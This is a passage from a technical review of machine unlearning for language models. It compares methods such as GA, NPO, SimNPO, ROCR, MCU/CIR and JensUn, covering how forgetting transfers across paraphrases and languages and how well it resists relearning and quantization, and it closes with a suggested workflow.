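Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, compared unlearning with and without paraphrases, using 100 questions about little-known historical topics such as the Cod Wars. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the answers, with either ten passes over data that included five paraphrases of each question or sixty passes over the original questions alone, so the amount of training was about the same. They then tested the model on 15 new paraphrases of each question, with and without other questions and answers placed in front, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every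 time.

| Method, with a retain term | Forgotten facts still recoverable, original questions only | The same, with paraphrases | Accuracy on facts to be kept, original questions only | The same, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76% | 76% | 60% | 60% |
| GA | 0% | 2% | 49% | 47% |
| NPO | 3% | 6% | 14% | 45% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 32% | 45% | 50% |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original model. Training on paraphrases didn't help it forget more, even though it had plenty of room to improve. GA and NPO had almost no room to improve because they had already made the answers unrecoverable through questions they never trained on. High alignment would explain that, since all the paraphrases share an answer, but overshooting during sixty passes of training would explain it too.

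The clearest gain in the paraphrased runs was in what the model retained after NPO. These runs also used a paraphrased retain set, which may have caused the gain. That would fit Shao and colleagues' finding that retain training can protect particular wordings more than the underlying facts.

Translations are a better test of the formula because they usually change the answer's tokens too. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* taught three small models invented biographies in six languages, then used SimNPO to unlearn them in one, two or three of those languages. It compared each model with one that had never learned the facts, and stopped when about 95% of the difference in answer probability had disappeared in the languages used for unlearning, so those wordings always ended at about the same point. In the other languages, the average share removed was 18% after unlearning in one language,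 41% after two and 64% after three. These averages cover nine combinations of model and language group.

The formula applies to logit gaps, and these figures are probabilities, so 0.18 should not be used as the cosine. Doing so would predict only 31% for two languages and 40% for three. In the earlier example, where a trained wording falls from 0.99 to 0.01, a cosine of 0.3 reduces the probability for an unseen wording by 13%, 41% and 64% after training on one, two and three wordings. The match is close, but 0.3 was chosen to fit the figures rather than measured, and real answers have many tokens. The formula can describe the rise, but this result does not show that it explains it.

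Forgetting spread much further when the model had learned the facts in only one language. Unlearning in that language with SimNPO removed 82% of the knowledge that had become accessible in other languages. This is probably because a model that was never trained on a fact in Spanish has to retrieve it through weights shared with the original language, whereas a model that was trained on it in Spanish may have another way to retrieve it. A forget set should therefore cover the forms in which the model learned the fact as well as those in which users are likely to ask about it.

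Unlearning doesn't always transfer between questions, even when they share the same answer. In one example, the researchers unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in the Roman alphabet, with answers in the native script. The answer's probability fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 for the Romanized question, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the same question in native script.

Training on all six languages reduced leakage more than training on a well-chosen set of three, but it also produced more unreadable answers. The models gave away the full answer to 55% of the forgotten questions with English alone, 20% with the three languages, and 14% with all six. The share of unreadable answers to those questions rose from 3% to 13% and then 17%.

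The choice of languages also matters. English was the best single training language in eight of the nine combinations, but the best set of three included it in only six. Llama leaked 32% of the answers in full when the researchers trained it on its three best individual languages, and 26% when they trained it on a set chosen to cover the other languages. This fits the general transfer formula, in which a wording adds little if it is closely aligned with one already on the list.

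A more direct use of gradient alignment had mixed results. The researchers measured gradient cosines between languages on harmless text and gave more weight to training languages that seemed likely to help the least-covered language. For Qwen, trained on English, Arabic and Japanese, this reduced full leakage from 34.3% to 29.6%. With the Arabic and Japanese weights swapped, leakage still fell to 30.9%, so most of the reduction didn't depend on which of those two languages got which weight. For Llama, the weighting reduced leakage from 32% to 26% but raised gibberish from 6% to 18%.

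### Finding the texts to forget

A request to forget something rarely comes with a complete list of texts. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing particular songs and books. A narrow change is right for these requests, because the model should still be able to answer questions about the works.

This is difficult because quotations are scattered across the training data. In one training corpus, matches of five consecutive words covered 94% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". The matching passages came from at least 147 documents, and web pages that repeat the lyrics include program code and a food review. Some overlap predates the work, as when a new song quotes an old poem.

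Jha and colleagues used a standard keyword search to collect texts related to 50 works, then unlearned them with SimNPO. Across six models, the models could on average reproduce 21% fewer of the passages requested for removal, but also 23% fewer passages from works that nobody had asked to remove. For Llama-3.1-8B, the unintended reduction (51%) was larger than the intended one (29%).

When the researchers trained directly on the passages used in the test, they suppressed the requested works almost completely, but other works still suffered and some models lost general ability. So even an ideal forget set didn't confine the effect to the texts in it. A larger forget set can make this worse if its texts have more in common with ordinary songs than with the passages the model has memorised. Before adding a retrieved text, an engineer should check that the model assigns it a high probability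 and that the text's gradient aligns better with the target passage than with passages to be kept.

### Forgetting that has to survive disturbances

Another approach recalculates the training requirement from the current model. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) asks for a low loss at the current weights and at all weights within a small distance ρ of them. For unlearning, this means finding a weight change δ that keeps the logit gap m below its threshold τ under every small disturbance ε:

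$$\max_{|\varepsilon|\le\rho}\;m(\theta+\delta+\varepsilon)\le\tau$$

Each update usually takes a small step in the direction that most undoes the forgetting, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training because each update needs two gradients.

In a linear model, the worst disturbance raises the trained gap by ρ|g|. The smallest change that still meets the threshold therefore has length

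$$\frac{d}{|g|}+\rho$$

and points in the same direction as before. Take the two-weight example with a cosine of 0.1 and set ρ to 1. The smallest change grows from 2.9 to 3.9, but the probability of an unseen wording falls only from 0.975 to 0.966. The requirement has made the patch deeper without making it much wider. In a real network, SAM might also find a region where the wordings are better aligned, but nothing in the requirement ensures it.

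The available results suggest that this protection is limited. Singh and colleagues describe SAM as only a partial remedy for relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAM, like simpler methods, mostly changes a few strongly varying directions in the model's internal activity, and that relearning easily reverses these changes.

Disturbing the input or the internal activity is closer to changing the wording. At each update, the engineer searches for a small change r to the activity h that makes the forgotten answer most likely, then trains the model to keep the answer unlikely even with that change:

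$$\min_\theta\;\max_{|r|\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta(y\mid h+r)$$

This training covers any paraphrase that produces activity within distance ε of the trained wording's activity, even if nobody has written that paraphrase down. But the answer y stays fixed, so disturbing the activity that produces "1947" doesn't train the model to withhold the letter "A" when a multiple-choice question lists 1947 as option A. The letter needs its own loss term.

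The search also uses the model's own gradients, so training can succeed by making the search less effective, as Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers. Disturbances computed on another copy of the model, or searches from random starting points, help reveal when this has happened.

A simpler version searches over real sentences. After each round, the engineer generates new paraphrases and adds those for which the model still ranks the answer most probable. The search covers only the kinds of wording the generator produces, so the engineer should keep some formats out of training for the final test. Even so, searching over paraphrases can reveal facts that the original questions miss. On the RWKU benchmark of facts about famous people, GA with a retain term scored 0% on the original questions about the facts to be forgotten. When Singh and colleagues counted a fact as remembered if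 any of their variations recovered it, the score was 22%.

### Redirecting the concept inside the model

Ye and colleagues changed how the model recognises the subject that all the wordings share, instead of adding more wordings. Their method, rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), edits one MLP layer so that the name "Stephen King" produces activity like that of another name, such as "Donald Trump".

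The method runs five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model. At the last token of the name, it records the average MLP coefficients k and the average activity h_f after the layer. It uses other sentences to get the corresponding activity h_t for "Donald Trump". The aim is to change the MLP's output by h_t − h_f whenever coefficients like k occur.

To protect other knowledge, the method collects coefficients from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and finds the directions that none of them use. Let q be the part of k that lies in those directions. The published matrix formula for the change to the layer's value matrix then simplifies to

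$$\Delta=\frac{(h_t-h_f)\,q^\top}{1+|q|^2}$$

This matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, q. For a new set of coefficients k′, it changes the MLP's output by h_t − h_f multiplied by

$$\frac{q\cdot k'}{1+|q|^2}$$

Coefficients with no component along q leave the output unchanged. For "Stephen King", the output moves by a fraction |q|²/(1 + |q|²) of the intended distance, which is 90% when |q|² is 9 but only 50% when |q|² is 1. So a concept that shares nearly all its coefficients with ordinary text is hard to redirect by this method.

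The formula also penalises large changes, so ROCR makes a nearly minimal change too. It is more likely to affect many wordings because it acts on the subject's internal representation instead of the probability of a listed sentence. It also changes value vectors, the part of the MLP that Hong and colleagues found plays little part in ordinary fine-tuning-based unlearning.

The table shows the percentage fall in answer probability, first for facts to be forgotten and then for facts to be kept.

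| Model | Simple question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Split-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 71 / 3 | 60 / 8 | 24.5 / 3 | 29 / 2 |
| Mistral | 59 / 7 | 45 / 6 | 19 / 2 | 22 / rise of 3 |

On both models, ROCR caused more forgetting than GA in the first three formats. It also did less damage to the facts to be kept, except on Mistral's multiple-choice items, where the damage was small with both methods (2% for ROCR and 1% for GA). After correction for guessing, assuming four options, ROCR achieved 38% of complete forgetting on multiple choice for Llama and 29% for Mistral, compared with 31% and 5% for GA. This is a clear improvement on Mistral, but the correct letter is still far too likely for the facts to count as erased.

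An edit takes 21 seconds once the Wikipedia statistics are available, compared with up to 40 minutes for preference training. Editing works best in fairly early layers, because in the earliest layers the model may not yet have assembled the name into a concept, and in later ones it has already begun to retrieve facts about the person.

A redirected model can produce confident falsehoods. When asked for Stephen King's first published novel, one such model output *The Art of the Deal*. This is a serious defect if the person is real. Redirecting the name to random noise removes the need to choose another person, but was slightly less effective.

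The edit also depends on the subject's name appearing in the prompt. "Who wrote *Carrie*?" doesn't contain "Stephen King", so the edit may not take effect, even though the answer reveals the same fact. Tests should therefore include questions that identify the subject indirectly or ask for its name. They should also check how easily the model relearns the fact, because reversing one rank-one change would restore the original model.

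### Changing less dominant directions

Xiao and colleagues addressed relearning by changing the directions in which unlearning alters the model's activity. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's MLP activity on the forget set and found its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activity varies along them. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. GA mainly changed the activity along these few, and later retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change.

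Their simplified theory treats the model as linear near its current weights. After T steps of relearning, it predicts that the recovered share of the change along direction i is about

$$1-\exp(-a\,\sigma_i^2\,T)$$

where σ_i² is the variance along that direction and a is a constant. If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, relearning recovers only about 2% of the change along the weaker one by the time it has recovered 90% along the stronger one. The theory assumes that the attacker's texts vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

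Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the average and the strongest directions from the model's internal activity before computing the forgetting loss. It works with losses on that activity, such as RMU, which pushes the activity towards a random vector, and MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs away from their original directions. CIR instead removes the dominant directions from the gradient before each update.

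The researchers trained models to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, retrained each model on 80% of the forget set, and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. The original model scored 57.6% on the hazardous questions and 65.1% on MMLU, a general benchmark.

| Method | MMLU | Hazardous questions after unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
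| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with both | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU alone barely improved RMU's resistance to relearning and slightly lowered MMLU. Combining it with CIR gave the best results, but most of the improvement for MLP Breaking came from CIR. These results support the view that the direction of the change matters for relearning, but they don't show that changes along minor directions affect more wordings. An engineer would need to test that separately, because a minor direction could be specific to one wording.

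### Moving further from the starting weights

A larger change is useful only if training can continue without destroying the model. Singh and colleagues therefore developed JensUn, which replaces GA's unbounded loss with a bounded one, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions and can't exceed log 2 per token. JensUn uses it to train the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the material to be forgotten.

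Let u be the probability of the next token in the refusal. The total size of the push on the token scores is

$$u(1-u)\log\left(\frac{1+u}{u}\right)$$

for the new loss and 2(1 − u) for ordinary training on the refusal. At u = 0.001, these are about 0.007 and 2.0. The new loss therefore starts gently, which gives the retain term time to respond before the model has changed much.

Retraining on the retain set raised worst-case accuracy on the forgotten facts to 23% after 200 steps of unlearning, but to only 3% after 400. For GA with a retain term, it reached 53% in both cases. In a separate test, the researchers retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten facts from two of the five topics. Accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits didn't restore the facts either.

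These are strong results, but the tests on the historical facts used only English questions with free-form answers. The model also learns a specific refusal, which could hide an answer in one format and leave it available in another. The refusal didn't spread widely to neighbouring facts. Only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related questions contained a refusal or were badly degraded.

Raising the learning rate is another way to move the weights further and make forgetting more robust to quantization. If a group of weights is rounded in steps of 0.01, a weight has to move by 0.01 to guarantee that its rounded value changes. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001, this takes about 1,000 updates in the same direction. Moving all 6.7 billion weights of Llama 2 that far would give a Euclidean distance of 819, compared with 82 for moving 1% of them. Restricting the larger updates to selected layers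 can therefore limit the total change, though the remaining change may still do harm.

Training only some layers can make the change affect more wordings, depending on which layers the engineer selects. In the two-weight example, training only the shared weight suppresses every wording, while training only a private weight suppresses just one. The best candidates are layers where the wordings' gradients align with one another but not with the retain set's gradients. Choosing layers only because their gradients are large could select private weights and make the change narrower.

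The optimizer matters for the same reason, since sign-based steps can raise or lower transfer depending on which weight is more sensitive. The spectral steps that Choi and colleagues describe equalise the strengths of a gradient's directions. For one wording and one answer token, the gradient of the final matrix has only one direction, so these steps change the size of that matrix's update but not its direction. A spectral optimizer can still increase transfer by moving other matrices more, or by balancing several wordings in a batch, but robustness to rounding wouldn't by itself show that transfer had increased.

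A more radical alternative is to stop looking for a solution near the present weights and instead look for the simplest model that fits the retain data. One measure of simplicity is the Euclidean length of the weights themselves. If the present model already fits every retained example exactly, the gradient of the retain loss gives no guidance. For a squared loss, it is

$$2\sum_i\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$$

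where f is the model's prediction. Every error in the sum is zero, so the whole gradient is zero, even though the model may still contain the forgotten fact. The gradients of the predictions themselves are generally not zero. They show which movements would disturb the retained examples, so training can shorten the weights by moving perpendicular to them.

In the two-weight example, if no retained text uses either weight, both are zero in the simplest model. The correct token and its rival are then equally likely for every wording that depends on those weights, and the method needs no list of wordings. But choosing the simplest model would also remove any useful knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover, which makes the approach risky for a language model. Ordinary language models also don't fit their texts perfectly, so their loss gradients aren't exactly zero.

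### An order of work

1. Before training, measure the fact in several formats and languages, including indirect questions and multiple choice. Compute the gradient alignment between wordings and compare it with their alignment with unrelated text. If it is low, add the least-covered wordings first. If it is already high, more paraphrases will probably add little.

2. Check the forget and retain sets. Remove forget texts that the model doesn't know and vary the wording of the retain set. Keep some formats and neighbouring facts entirely out of training.

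3. Start with a bounded loss or NPO, plus a retain term, and save the model often. Stop when the trained wordings score about as well as comparable facts the model never learned. A lower score may come from overshooting.

4. Test the untrained formats at that point. If only paraphrases recover the fact, add the ones that work best and repeat the run. If several formats that name the subject recover it, try redirection in an early layer. If only the multiple-choice letter survives, train on items with the correct option in different positions, then test a new format.

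5. If all the formats fail, test rounding and brief retraining. When rounding restores the answer, compare it with random noise of the same size before raising the learning rate. When retraining restores facts it didn't include, try filtering the dominant directions from the gradient or running a bounded loss for longer.

6. Watch generated answers as well as benchmark scores. In one of Singh and colleagues' runs, SimNPO lowered MMLU only from 59.6% to 57.7%, but its win rate against the original model's answers was 10%, where equal quality would give 50%. Stop the run and return to an earlier version if answers become repetitive or unreadable, or if neighbouring facts lose as much of their logit gap as untrained wordings of the forgotten fact.
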